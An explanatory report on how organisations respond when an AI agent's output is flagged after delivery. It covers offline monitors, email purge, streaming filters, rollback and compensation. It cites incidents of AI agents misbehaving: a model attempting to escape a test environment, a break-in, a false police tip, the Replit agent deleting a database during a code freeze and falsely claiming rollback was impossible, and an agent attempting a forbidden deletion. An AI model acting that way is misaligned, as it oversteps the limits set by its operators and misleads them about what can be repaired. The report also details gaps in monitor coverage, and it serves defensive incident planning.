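# What organisations do when an AI agent's output is flagged after delivery

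## What a late flag is and what must be decided

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email, editing a file, querying a database or making a payment, and carries them out through tools. A plain chatbot only returns text to the user. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, says an agent usually has at least one generative model and software around it that supplies the tools, and sometimes has several sub-agents. The guidance uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, as the current US administration does.

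Organisations use software to check what AI agents produce. A classifier sorts a text or an action into categories, such as permitted and prohibited. A monitor is often a second language model that reads the agent's transcript, the running record of what the agent received, wrote and did, and raises a flag when something looks wrong. Some checks run before the output is delivered. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a classifier for the company's security tests that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human when a model tries to break out of the test environment. An offline monitor works afterwards. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, describes how monitors at frontier AI companies review transcripts of actions that agents have already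 executed, and how human reviewers judge whatever the monitors flag and choose a response. An offline monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) accordingly treats asynchronous monitoring and blocking interventions under separate headings.

Delivery is the moment when a person can read an output or another system can act on it. A late flag is a warning from a classifier or reviewer that arrives after delivery. The term is broader than "control incident", which NIST, NSA and CISA define as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the limits its operator has set. Their definition excludes actions an attacker covertly instructed the agent to take, because those count as instructed. It would probably also exclude an accidental mix-up of two customers' files. A late flag can concern any of these cases, because the organisation's practical problem is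 the same whatever the cause.

### Why flags arrive late

Waiting for every check slows an agent down. *Cadence* (2026), a paper on guiding coding agents, describes two kinds of check. Rule-based tools compare each proposed action with known bad patterns, such as an agent looping over the same steps, and can block a match immediately. To catch a broader range of misbehaviour, developers use a language model that reads the transcript while the agent keeps working. The agent loses little time, but a severe error can become an unrecoverable failure before the inspection finishes.

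Blocking checks can be fast. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a filter called Aegis that examines every tool call before it runs. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, stopped all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly caught 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The attack set was small, though, and such a filter works best on problems that are visible in the call itself. A reviewer that needs the whole session has to wait for it to end. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents did this, then reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes.

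Other harms do not show in any single session. Chetan Arora of Monash University, in The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, points to slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic enough to set off an alarm, and to coordination between agents that is visible only across the group. According to a security blogger's commentary on Anthropic's risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company caught several attacks run through hijacked customer accounts only by looking across many requests over time. By the time such a pattern emerges, most of the outputs in it have long since been delivered.

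Monitors never read some traffic. According to the same commentary, Anthropic's offline monitoring of internal use covered all the extended-reasoning output from common agent frameworks, 25% of consequential tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of most other traffic involving tools and about 0.02% of the remainder. The security incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%, according to the commentary. At that rate, the monitor has a 1 in 500 chance of reading any given bad request. If it samples requests independently, it has about an 18% chance of reading at least one request from an episode of 100 bad requests (1 − 0.998^100), and about a 63% chance for an episode of 500. Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had extended offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use.

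Some harm is discovered only because someone looks again. In August 2026, while collecting transcripts its first search had missed, Anthropic found a break-in that one of its models had committed that January (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic, 2026).

In testing, a delay can be deliberate. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends "silent monitoring", in which the monitor receives the agent's records but sends no findings back to it, because an agent that notices it is being observed may change its behaviour. An alert may then lead only to closer observation. The evaluators set stopping conditions in advance, and the controls end the run when it meets them.

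### The decisions

A late flag raises seven questions. They need not come in this order, and different people may work on several at once.

- Is the flag right? Somebody has to compare the output with the evidence, and people get this wrong in both directions. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed correct flags on faulty training environments as false alarms, which left the faulty environments in use for longer. Sometimes the record cannot settle the matter. Nian and colleagues call a rule "undecidable" when the log lacks a field the rule depends on: nobody can check whether an agent had approval if the log has no place for approvals.
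- Should the agent stop? The US agencies advise operators to write down their responses to defined scenarios beforehand and to build the means of enforcing them automatically. Their guidance also calls for shutdown policies that cover a monitor failing or someone tampering with it, and for tests of the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms before a restart, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.
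- Can the organisation take the output back, or undo what it did? Retraction means removing or replacing delivered content, or telling the recipient that it is withdrawn. Rollback restores a system to an earlier recorded state. Where neither works there is compensation, a new action that offsets the old one, such as a refund. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists sending communications as irreversible, alongside financial transactions and deleting data.
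- What else depends on it? A downstream system is any tool, database, inbox or other agent that receives the output. Quarantine isolates the output and everything derived from it, so that they survive as evidence but nobody can use them. To find the derived items, staff need lineage, a record of which later files, memories, decisions and messages came from which output.
- Who has to deal with it, and how soon? Triage sorts flags by severity and credibility. Paging interrupts a named on-call person who must respond at once; everything else joins a queue.
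- Whom should the organisation tell outside? The US guidance separates affected parties, government and the public, and gives each its own practice.
- What must it keep? The audit trail is the stored record of what the agent produced and what people and monitors did about it, with names and times. Deleting a harmful file in a hurry can destroy the only proof of what was in it. The gap can also open much earlier: at Anthropic, a setting that switched off a safety filter for contractors' traffic switched off the log of its flags as well, so that only the raw transcripts remained to search, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported.

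Participants at a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Organisations therefore have good reason to settle some of these questions in advance, and to let software take easily reversed steps, such as pausing an agent, before anyone confirms that the flag is right.

### Measuring the delay

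The exposure window runs from delivery to containment, the point at which the organisation has stopped the output from spreading through any system it controls. It has three parts:

exposure window = detection delay + decision delay + containment time

Detection delay runs from delivery to the flag. Decision delay runs from the flag until someone with authority orders a response or a preset rule triggers one. Containment time runs from then until the response has taken effect. Separating the three is useful because their remedies differ. Faster or broader monitoring shortens detection delay, while staffing and clear authority shorten decision delay. Containment time depends mostly on engineering, such as whether anyone can find the copies of the output.

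Each affected person has their own notification delay, which runs from delivery until they learn what happened. This delay is separate from the window's three parts, because an organisation may warn people while it is still tracing copies or long after it has closed everything down.

Published figures often measure delays between different points, so they need careful reading. A security executive's opinion piece in TechRadar, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, cites a detection delay of 72 days for a false tip from an Anthropic model to the Philadelphia police, and a notification delay of 84 days for a breach that OpenAI reported to the Australian government. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives a median of 70 days, which a security company calculated from 59 public incidents. This median measures the time from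 an agent's first harmful action to disclosure by the company involved, not how long the agent stayed active. The "audit detection latency" of Nian and colleagues runs from a violation to a verdict on it, so it includes the detection delay and the part of the decision delay spent checking the flag.

An organisation can also respond quickly once it learns of a problem and still have been exposed for a long time. In April 2026 contractors obtained a key that gave access to Anthropic's models, and they could reach one of them, Mythos Preview, for roughly two weeks. According to the commentary on its risk report, Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. Those 90 minutes cover decision and containment, and nearly all the exposure came before them. The breach involved no agent output, but the same gap can occur when an output is flagged late. GovAI asks companies to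 publish the lag between an attack and its detection, which such response times leave out.

### An emailed file, minute by minute

In a hypothetical case, customer A of an energy supplier asks for last year's bills. The supplier's AI support agent picks the wrong file and emails A the bills of another customer, B, with B's address and bank details. The session ends ten minutes later, and an offline monitor flags the transcript 30 minutes after that.

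| Minute | What happens | What the supplier can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Just before 0 | The agent attaches B's file | Everything: a check that compares the customer number in the file with the recipient's would stop the email |
| 0 | The email reaches A's inbox, on another company's mail server | The supplier cannot delete that copy, but a warning could still reach A before A opens it |
| 3 | The agent saves the file in A's account folder | Staff could remove this copy before anything uses it |
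| 15 | A billing agent reads the folder and sets A's monthly payment from B's consumption | Staff can still correct the payment, but now have two items to find |
| 25 | A opens the attachment | Nobody can make A unsee it; the supplier can only ask A to delete it and not pass it on |
| 40 | The monitor flags the transcript; software suspends the agent's access to email, saves the evidence and pages the on-call employee | Customers who write in from now on are safe from the same fault |
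| 55 | The employee confirms the error and orders containment | Staff can trace and isolate the internal copies |
| 58 | The supplier tells A what happened and asks A to delete the file | A may still not have forwarded it |
| 70 | Staff have quarantined the saved file and the payment figure, and have checked the agent's other emails | Inside the supplier, only repair remains |
| 180 | The supplier tells B | B can start watching the bank account |

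The exposure window is 70 minutes, made up of 40 minutes of detection, 15 of decision and 15 of containment. The notification delay is 58 minutes for A, which was told before containment, and 180 minutes for B, which was told after it. B had the most to lose and was told last, although the supplier knew enough to warn it at minute 55.

Even if a faster monitor had raised the flag at minute 20, while the attachment was still unopened, the supplier would still have needed 15 minutes to decide and three more to write to A. The warning would have gone out at minute 38, well after A opened the file. The supplier would have done better to send a link to a file on its own server, because it could have disabled the link at any time. That would have protected B completely only if the supplier had disabled the link before minute 25, but the link would also have left a record of whether A opened the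 file.

The supplier sensibly suspended the agent's email at minute 40, before anyone had confirmed the flag. If the flag had been wrong, some customers would have waited 15 minutes for a reply. Waiting for confirmation would have let the agent keep answering customers during that time with the same faulty file search.

The supplier has to keep the wrong file as evidence of exactly which of B's details went out, but each extra copy of B's bank details adds risk. So staff move one copy to a store that only the investigators can open and delete the one in A's folder. They also keep the transcript, the flag, the time of each step and the name of the employee who confirmed the error.

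None of this covers the copy in A's inbox. If A replies the next morning, 17 hours after the email went out, that the file is gone, the supplier could fairly report a window of 70 minutes for its own systems and 17 hours for B's data. It would have only A's word for the 17-hour figure.

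## Taking back text that has already been shown

The energy supplier could not delete the email in customer A's inbox because another company runs that mailbox. The company that runs a mailbox can often remove delivered messages, and mail providers were doing this before AI agents began writing emails. With chatbots, the same problem arises sooner, because people read the text while the model is still producing it.

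### Email: zero-hour auto purge

Zero-hour auto purge, or ZAP, is a feature of Microsoft's hosted email. Microsoft built it for messages that filters miss on arrival. Some carry malware too new for any filter to recognise. Others turn harmful only after delivery, for instance when the sender changes the web page behind a link. ZAP works in four steps:

1. The message passes the filters and reaches the inbox.
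2. Microsoft keeps updating its signatures, the patterns by which its filters recognise spam and malware. ZAP checks the last 48 hours of delivered mail against the new ones.
3. When a message matches, ZAP gives it a new verdict and looks up the action that the recipient's organisation has set for that verdict.
4. ZAP moves the message to the junk folder or to quarantine. It does not notify the recipient of the move.

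| New verdict | Messages affected | What ZAP does |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | Read and unread | Quarantines the message; the recipient can at most ask for its release |
| High-confidence phishing | Read and unread | The same |
| Other phishing | Read and unread | Junk folder or quarantine, depending on the organisation's policy |
| Spam | Unread only | Junk folder or quarantine, depending on the organisation's policy |

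The difference between read and unread mail makes sense because spam can do little more harm once someone has read it, whereas a phishing link stays dangerous as long as the reader can go back and click it. Despite its name, the purge deletes nothing, so the organisation still has the message as evidence and can restore it if the verdict was wrong.

The 48-hour limit is the most important one for AI output. A monitor as quick as OpenAI's internal one would flag output in time, but the flag on the false tip to the Philadelphia police would have come far too late. ZAP also covers only mailboxes in Microsoft's cloud, so it cannot remove a copy that the recipient has forwarded to another provider.

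An organisation can easily disable ZAP through its own settings without noticing. If its policy for spam or ordinary phishing is to label the subject line, redirect the message or delete it, ZAP takes no action after delivery. Lists of allowed senders and mail-routing rules can also override ZAP. When an administrator reports a message that the filter caught by mistake, the resulting exception lasts by default until 45 days after its last use, and it applies even if the filter classifies a message as malware.

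ZAP previously did not remove messages from the Deleted Items folder, where recipients could still open them. Microsoft's *MC1323263* (2026), a notice to administrators, announced that ZAP would start covering that folder in June 2026, with the change complete by late July. Removal can also fail. An older notice, *MC362283*, introduced an alert for such failures, after which somebody has to remove the message by hand.

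ZAP's moves appear in Microsoft's mail-flow report and threat-hunting tool, but the mailbox audit log does not record them as system actions. An investigator who reads only that log could conclude that the message never moved.

ZAP would not have helped the energy supplier. It detects malware, phishing and spam, and an email with the wrong customer's bills is none of these. The recipient's organisation also controls the settings, so the sender cannot use ZAP to recall its own mistaken email.

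Messages in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat, are easier to take back than emails. Each recipient of an email has a separate copy, but everyone in a Teams chat sees the same one, so blocking it once removes it for all of them. A link sent instead of an attachment has the same advantage. The block applies to everyone in the chat even if the organisation has exempted some of them from ZAP, as long as at least one recipient is not exempt. In Teams, ZAP covers only internal messages, again for up to 48 hours, and does not work in private channels. Microsoft's *MC1187837* (2025) announced that ZAP for Teams would be on by default from January 2026 in the cheaper of the two plans that include it.

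### Buffer first or stream at once

A language model produces its answer in tokens, small pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. An app can wait and show the whole answer at once, or it can stream the answer, showing each piece as it arrives. The usual argument for streaming is that people dislike waiting. Pratik (2025), in *Real‑Time AI Streaming with Azure OpenAI and SignalR*, tells developers that waiting for a full response feels slow and breaks engagement.

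A service that streams its output can run safety checks in two ways. It can buffer the output, collecting a stretch of text and checking it before releasing it. Or it can send each token as it is generated and run the check in parallel, so that any flag comes after the flagged text has been sent.

Azure OpenAI, the Microsoft service through which companies build on OpenAI's models, buffers by default. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the service fills a buffer, runs the filter on it, and either returns that chunk or blocks it and sends an error, repeating this until the answer ends. Developers notice the pauses. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a popular programming toolkit, describes text that arrives slowly and in big chunks, and passes on users' suggestion to switch to the other mode, Asynchronous Filter. A developer in the forum thread *GPT4o Hangs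 after first chunk* made the switch and reported that the model "started responding in lightning speed".

Microsoft at first restricted this mode to approved, trusted customers with certain uses, because harmful passages could reach the user before the filter caught them (Zarfati, 2023, *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*). In October 2024 Microsoft's *Content filtering* still listed it as a preview for approved customers. The mode is now open to everyone, but the risk remains, and each customer is responsible for managing it.

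### Azure's Asynchronous Filter

In this mode the app receives two kinds of message on the same stream. Some carry new text and no safety result. Others, called annotations, carry a safety result and no new text. Three numbers in each annotation link the result to the text:

- **start_offset** is the position where the stretch of text covered by the result begins.
- **end_offset** is the position where that stretch ends.
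- **check_offset** is the position up to which the service has finished checking. It never goes down, and every later annotation ends beyond it.

All three count characters from the start of the prompt. In one of Microsoft's samples, the user asks "What is color?", which is 14 characters long, but the first annotation starts at position 44, apparently because the service also counts some formatting around the question. An app that subtracts only the length of the question will remove the wrong text.

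If the filter finds a violation, the service sends a final message with the reason "content_filter" and stops the stream. Microsoft guarantees that this signal arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text.

In a second sample, the user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the model starts to supply them token by token. An annotation then marks characters 65 to 1,056 as safe with respect to hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The next message covers the same 991 characters but flags protected material, meaning known text such as song lyrics, and the stream ends. An app that treated the first annotation as final clearance would have been wrong. It could have avoided this by reading the check_offset, which was 65 in both messages because the service had not finished checking any of those characters.

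In the "What is color?" sample, the last annotation, which covers text up to position 571, arrives after the message that marks the answer as complete. An app that stops listening at that message would miss a flag on the end of the text. If the answer is short, the app could easily receive all of the text before any annotation.

The service only sends the signal. Removing the text is the job of the customer's own app, and Microsoft strongly recommends that customers build this in, either by redacting the text or by giving the user other safety information. A working redaction takes several steps:

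1. Keep the received text together with the position of each piece.
2. Keep listening until the stream itself closes.
3. When a violation arrives, convert its offsets into positions in the answer and replace that stretch on screen. The offsets are coarse, so it is often simpler to replace the whole answer.
4. Remove the text from the saved conversation too. Many apps send the earlier conversation back to the model with each new question, and the flagged passage would otherwise go with it.
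5. Find any other place where the app has put the text, such as a notification or a search index, and move one copy to restricted storage as evidence.

An app that skips all this still gets the faster stream, but the user sees an answer that breaks off mid-sentence with the harmful part still visible.

Text that the filter flags as protected material only after delivery may fall outside Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, the company's promise to defend customers against copyright claims over model output. In both modes, the customer pays for the tokens generated before the filter acted.

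### Amazon Bedrock

Bedrock, Amazon's equivalent service, offers the same choice. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default synchronous mode, in which guardrails (filters the customer configures) scan each chunk before Bedrock sends it. In asynchronous mode, Bedrock sends chunks immediately and scans them in the background. If the scan finds something inappropriate, the guardrails block later chunks, but the earlier ones stay on the user's screen unless the app removes them. AWS promises no maximum delay comparable to Microsoft's 1,000 characters.

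The other important difference between Bedrock's modes is masking. A guardrail that masks sensitive information replaces, say, a bank account number with a placeholder and lets the rest of the answer through. AWS does not support this in asynchronous mode, where the text is sent before the scan finishes. A developer can switch modes by changing a single parameter in the request, but one who switches to asynchronous mode to speed up a slow chatbot also loses masking.

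Azure also has a filter for personal information, which Microsoft's *Configure content filters* lists as a preview that is off by default. The asynchronous mode works with the optional filters, but it may flag personal details only after they have appeared on screen.

### What 1,000 characters amount to

Suppose a model streams 400 characters a second and the filter's signal comes 1,000 characters after the end of the offending passage, the latest Microsoft allows, which is a delay of 2.5 seconds. Suppose also that the user starts reading from the top at once, at four words (about 24 characters) a second. The table covers an offending passage of 100 characters at three places in the answer.

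| Offending passage | Fully sent after | Signal arrives after | The person has read | A program has received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters 1–100 | 0.25 s | 2.75 s | 66 characters, about two thirds of the passage | All of it |
| Characters 501–600 | 1.5 s | 4 s | 96 characters, none of them in the passage | All of it |
| Characters 2,001–2,100 | 5.25 s | 7.75 s | 186 characters, none of them in the passage | All of it |

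The app can usually remove a flagged passage before a human reader gets to it. In the last row, the reader would have needed 83 seconds to reach the passage, and the app can remove it in less than eight. The exceptions are the opening lines and anything that catches the eye of a person who skims, such as a number in bold or a block of code.

A program always has the whole passage 2.5 seconds before the signal. This does no harm if the program only displays text. But if it writes each piece to a database, forwards it to another agent or runs a command as soon as the command is complete, clearing the screen doesn't undo the action, and somebody has to reverse it.

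The app can avoid much of this by showing the text to the person at once but holding it back from every other system until the stream has closed without a violation. This delays the other systems by a few seconds, which rarely matters.

The 2.5 seconds depends on the assumed speed of the model, because Microsoft states its guarantee in characters, not time. A faster model would shorten the delay, but at 50 characters a second the signal could take 20 seconds, and the person would read much of the text in the meantime. More importantly, the calculation applies only to flags from the filter itself. If a reviewer finds the problem the next day, the person has already read everything.

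### Answers that vanished on screen

Users have seen chatbots take back text since at least 2023. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2023) posted an example in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, threatened its user and then deleted the message. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, preserves the post.

The best-documented cases come from the app and website of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. They involve political censorship rather than safety, but the two look the same to the user. When Fortune (2025) asked about the history of Tiananmen Square, the chatbot began to type out information about the 1989 massacre, then deleted it and showed a stock message: "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." When asked about the Uyghurs, it wrote several paragraphs on human rights violations, then replaced them with the same message.

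DeepSeek's chatbot sometimes replaced an answer only after displaying all of it. In a test by the technology site Ars Technica, *The questions the Chinese government doesn’t want DeepSeek AI to answer*, it showed a long chain of reasoning and a complete, detailed answer about funding protests in Tibet before replacing the answer. This suggests that a check ran on the finished text, though DeepSeek's exact method is not visible from outside. NBC News' *On DeepSeek, you can watch AI navigate censorship in real time* reported that the deletions seemed to occur when people used the company's own app or website. That would fit a filter in the service around the model, not in the model itself.

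Users kept recordings of deleted answers, and the deletions made those answers newsworthy. Futurism's *I'm Sorry Dave* describes a Reddit user's screen recording of one such answer. In August 2025, the advocacy group MRC Free Speech America asked DeepSeek's chatbot about a protest that had followed a case of school bullying. The chatbot wrote a long account with an exact timeline, then erased it. The group's *CCP Censors AI Chabot DeepSeek* (2025) includes the recording and quotes from the deleted text.

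Redaction is still useful, because most people do not record their screens, and removing a passage before the reader reaches it protects the reader. But an organisation should assume that copies of anything it has displayed may still exist, and it may still be legally responsible for a statement that it removed within seconds.

An organisation that withdraws an answer should also stop the same answer from coming back. NBC News found that the chatbot sometimes withdrew its answer to a question and at other times answered the same question immediately, so a user who lost an answer could get it back by asking again.

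A stock replacement message is also a poor form of retraction. If a health chatbot displays a dangerously high dose of a medicine and the app then swaps the answer for an invitation to change the subject, the reader may remember the number and has no reason to think it was wrong. The app should tell the reader that it has withdrawn the answer and that they should not rely on the dose, and it should direct them to a reliable source. ZAP can remove a phishing email without telling the recipient, who loses nothing of value, but someone who has just read medical advice needs a correction.

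### When to stream and when to buffer

Streaming with a parallel check suits text that a person reads on screen and that would do little harm in the few seconds before the app removes it. Microsoft gives internal development tools and creative writing assistants as examples, and adds that the app must be able to carry out the redaction.

Besides making the user wait, buffering requires repeated checks. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) sets the default interval for checking an agent's answer at 50 characters. At 400 characters a second, a buffer of that size fills in an eighth of a second, so the user barely notices the wait for it to fill, but the service has to run eight checks every second. AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* gives the example of a 5,000-character function, which needs 100 checks at that interval, and warns that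 completions can stall. A 1,000-character buffer would reduce the number of checks to five, but the user would then wait at least 2.5 seconds for each chunk.

Buffering is better when a few seconds of exposure is enough to cause harm, as with bank details or medical advice, or when another system acts on the text. Microsoft recommends it for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and for any app that cannot remove text afterwards. Text that the filter blocks never reaches anyone, so nobody has to retract it, explain it or trace its copies.

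However, buffering helps only with what the filter catches. Azure's default setting blocks content of medium and high severity and lets low severity through. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a request also completes without filtering if the system is down or too slow. The only sign is an error message in the results, which the app has to look for. No filter of this kind checks whether the customer number on a bill matches the recipient's. An organisation that buffers everything will get fewer late flags, but it still needs a way to withdraw text.

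Some software combines the two approaches. The AI module for Drupal, an open-source system for running websites, originally applied guardrails only to completed answers, so users of a streaming chatbot received the whole answer before a guardrail could act. Johansson's *Add streaming-aware guardrails that can buffer and evaluate content in real-time* proposed buffering text only where necessary. Drupal's *Sensitive Content Stream Filter* documents the resulting feature. Text streams normally until a start marker appears. The software then holds text back until the stop marker, replaces it with a message and resumes the stream. If the stop marker never comes, the user still sees the replacement message and none of the held text.

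This takes little compute and leaves nothing to retract. It works for passages that the operator can label in advance, such as internal notes that the model copies from a marked document. But if the model leaves out the start marker, the passage goes straight to the user.

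## Undoing what an agent has already done

Removing a flagged answer from an app quickly enough often solves the whole problem, but removing an agent's messages does not undo its changes to other systems. In July 2025 an AI agent from Replit, a company whose software writes and runs programs for its users, deleted the live database of the software investor Jason Lemkin during a code freeze, although he had told it not to touch anything. The agent then said that a rollback was impossible and that the data were gone forever. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data, as Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation*.

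Lemkin recovered the data only because an earlier state of the database still existed. Deleting the agent's messages would not have restored any records. The false statement about rollback was a separate danger, because a more trusting user might have believed it and given up.

An organisation should therefore not rely on the agent to say what it can undo. Vanlightly describes a second case, in which a user asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and each move to the missing folder destroyed a file. The agent then found the old folder empty and took this to mean the moves had succeeded. When the user asked it to undo them, it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed. Vanlightly concludes that recovery should depend on systems outside the agent,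 because the error that caused the damage also undermines the agent's attempts to repair it.

Correcting the data an agent used may not undo the decisions it based on that data. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026) tested biomedical research agents that read a file of predictions and then chose how to allocate laboratory tests. A faulty file changed 39 of their decisions. Replacing the file before the agent read it recovered all 39, as did restoring the agent's saved state from before the read. Replacing the file after the agent had read it recovered none. The decisions existed only as local records, so nobody had to undo any laboratory work.

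### Snapshots, delayed commit and compensation

A snapshot is a stored copy of a system's state at one moment. Restoring one is simple, but it erases every change made since. Suppose a shop takes a snapshot at noon, an agent corrupts its prices at 12:10, and the error is flagged at 14:30. Restoring the noon snapshot repairs the prices but erases two and a half hours of customers' orders.

A journal reduces this loss by recording every operation before the system applies it, so staff can restore the noon state and then reapply everything except the agent's changes. They must still find anything that depended on those changes, such as orders customers placed at the wrong prices, and decide what to do about it.

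The snapshot must also be sound. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a system for repairing AI-generated workflows, creates a restore point only after a state has passed its validation checks, which prevents a return to a state already known to be invalid. But an error flagged late is often one that earlier checks missed, so the newest restore point may contain the same error and staff may have to go back to an older one. They also need copies that the agent cannot change, because an agent that can delete both a database and its backups can make a mistake permanent.

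Delayed commit avoids much of this by keeping changes provisional. *Cordon* (2026) applies it to an agent's work on files and settings:

1. The agent's changes go into a shadow copy, and the real files stay as they were.
2. When the agent reads a file, it sees the shadow version, so it can build on its own work.
3. If the system approves the changes, it commits them, which means copying them into the real workspace.
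4. If it rejects them or time runs out, it discards the shadow copy.

If a late flag arrives before step 3, undoing the changes takes almost no work, because they haven't reached any other system. The hold must be longer than the monitor's usual delay plus the time needed to confirm a flag. A ten-minute hold would be of little use with a monitor like OpenAI's, which can take 30 minutes after a session ends. Cordon can hold only changes that pass through it. When a tool changes something through another channel, Cordon either blocks the tool or records that the agent has gone beyond what Cordon can recover.

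Compensation is for actions that have already taken effect elsewhere. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem set out the idea for databases in their 1987 paper "Sagas". A saga is a long task split into smaller transactions, T1 to Tn, each of which takes effect immediately. For each one, the designer also writes a compensating transaction, C1 to Cn. If the task fails after step j, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

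T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

If an agent has booked a flight and a hotel but then can't find a hire car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. It works in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. This only roughly restores the original state, since the hotel may keep a fee and another guest may have gone elsewhere while the room was taken.

*GoEX* (2024) applied these ideas to language models by proposing that a model act first and the user then check the result, with the option of undoing it. The paper calls this "post-facto LLM validation". People can often judge a result more easily than a proposed command, but the approach works only where undoing is possible. *GoEX* therefore also included damage confinement, which limits how much harm an action can do.

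The chance to undo an action can also expire. *MemTX* (2026), a memory system for agents, compensates for actions by tools that its operator has marked as reversible and records other actions as "leaked irreversible effects". The mark is fixed for each tool, so, as the paper acknowledges, the system cannot represent a refund that becomes final once the payment settles. This is a serious gap when a flag comes late, because a refund that is still reversible at 30 minutes may be final the next day.

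### A mistaken move-out

Suppose customer C of the energy supplier writes, "I may move out next month. What would I have to do?" The supplier's agent mistakes the question for notice that C is moving out and completes the whole move-out procedure in three minutes. The session ends at minute 5, and the offline monitor flags it at minute 35.

| Minute | What the agent does | What the supplier can do | What remains |
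|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closes C's account in the supplier's database | Restore the earlier version of C's record | Nothing, if no other process has used the closed record |
| 1 | Charges a final bill of €180 to C's card | Compensate C with a refund of €180, plus any bank fee the charge caused | Two entries on C's statement, and perhaps some days without the money |
| 2 | Emails C's landlord that C has moved out | Correct the statement in a second email | The landlord has read the first email and may have advertised the flat |
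| 3 | Clears the memory of C's meter, which held the only copy of this month's readings | Nothing that brings the readings back | The supplier has to estimate C's consumption |

Staff should restore only C's record. Returning the whole database to its state at minute 0 would also erase 35 minutes of other customers' payments and changes.

The most urgent repairs should come first. The landlord may act on the false email at any moment, so it should be corrected before the account record, which can wait a few minutes. Software that ran a saga's compensations strictly in reverse order would start with the meter, find no compensation for it and perhaps stop there.

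How far an action can be reversed depends on what the organisation has prepared as well as on the action itself. The supplier could easily have prevented the two worst outcomes. If it had held the email and the meter command for an hour, both would still have been waiting when the flag arrived, and staff would have had 27 minutes to confirm the mistake and cancel them before the email went out. With this delay, the landlord of a customer who really was moving would have heard an hour later. If the supplier had instead copied the readings before clearing the meter, staff could have restored them.

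### How rare rollback is in agent research

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed research on agents that keep information from one session to the next and act on it later. They distinguish three kinds of rollback:

- **Internal-state rollback** reverses a change in what the agent has stored, such as a false note in its memory that C has moved out.
- **Workflow rollback** compensates for the completed steps of a task that has several parts.
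- **External-effect rollback** undoes something the agent has already done outside its own systems, such as a payment or a deletion.

Of the 435 works classified, 27 (about 6%) had any rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with how agents retrieve stored information. The 27 include all three kinds of mechanism, so fewer than 27 works had one that can undo an external effect. None of the 435 reported how often recovery from corruption succeeded or what resources it required.

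The figure of 27 is an estimate. When a second person classified a sample of 236 works, the two coders agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as containing rollback. The collection is also incomplete, but the survey's search specifically targeted rollback and related controls, so it probably did not miss a large body of work on them. Even if there were several times as many works on rollback, there would still be far fewer than on retrieval. The survey covers research up to June 2026, and some later papers measure recovery, including the test with the 39 changed decisions.

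Commercial products have a similar gap. Ding and colleagues read the public documentation for the memory features of assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot. Users can often inspect, edit or delete what an assistant remembers, but the documentation rarely describes a way to reverse an outside action that a memory influenced. For example, C can delete the agent's false memory of the move, but that doesn't retract the email to the landlord.

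Rollback can also cause new harm by repeating an action. Suppose an agent makes a payment and its software crashes before recording it. After the restart, the record shows no payment, so the agent pays again. *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across different machines, reproduced this failure with a six-stage task. The researchers stopped the agent after an outside service had completed stage three but before the agent recorded it. Without a journal, the restarted agent repeated the first three stages, so six runs produced 54 outside effects instead of 36.

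With a journal, the agent paused at the stage whose result was unknown and did nothing more until a caller explicitly told it to retry. A caller who does so accepts the risk of a duplicate. A deduplication key, which is a fixed label for each intended operation, gives better protection. If the outside service receives the same label twice, it returns the first receipt and does nothing else. Mnemosyne labels its compensations the same way, so a restart does not, for instance, refund C twice.

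Language models make this harder, because an agent restored to an earlier point may write a slightly different request the second time. Ding and colleagues warn that the outside service can then treat the request as new and repeat a payment, or accept a permission the agent had already used up. The remedy they report is to record irreversible effects outside the state being restored and give the agent the recorded result when it reaches that step again.

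### When noticing the error is not enough

A small experiment shows how much it can matter whether an agent can still change its action when an error occurs. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) had a Claude Opus 5 agent book a clinic appointment through a system that silently stored a different value from the one the agent had chosen. Depending on the run, this happened either while the agent could still change its selection or at submission, after which the interface allowed no changes.

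The agent reread the booking and noticed the error every time. It repaired the booking in all 7 runs where the change came before commitment and in none of the 3 where it came after. In those 3 runs, it tried to delete the booking and create a new one, which the rules forbade. It could have reported the problem instead. On a real booking system, deleting first could also lose the slot to someone else.

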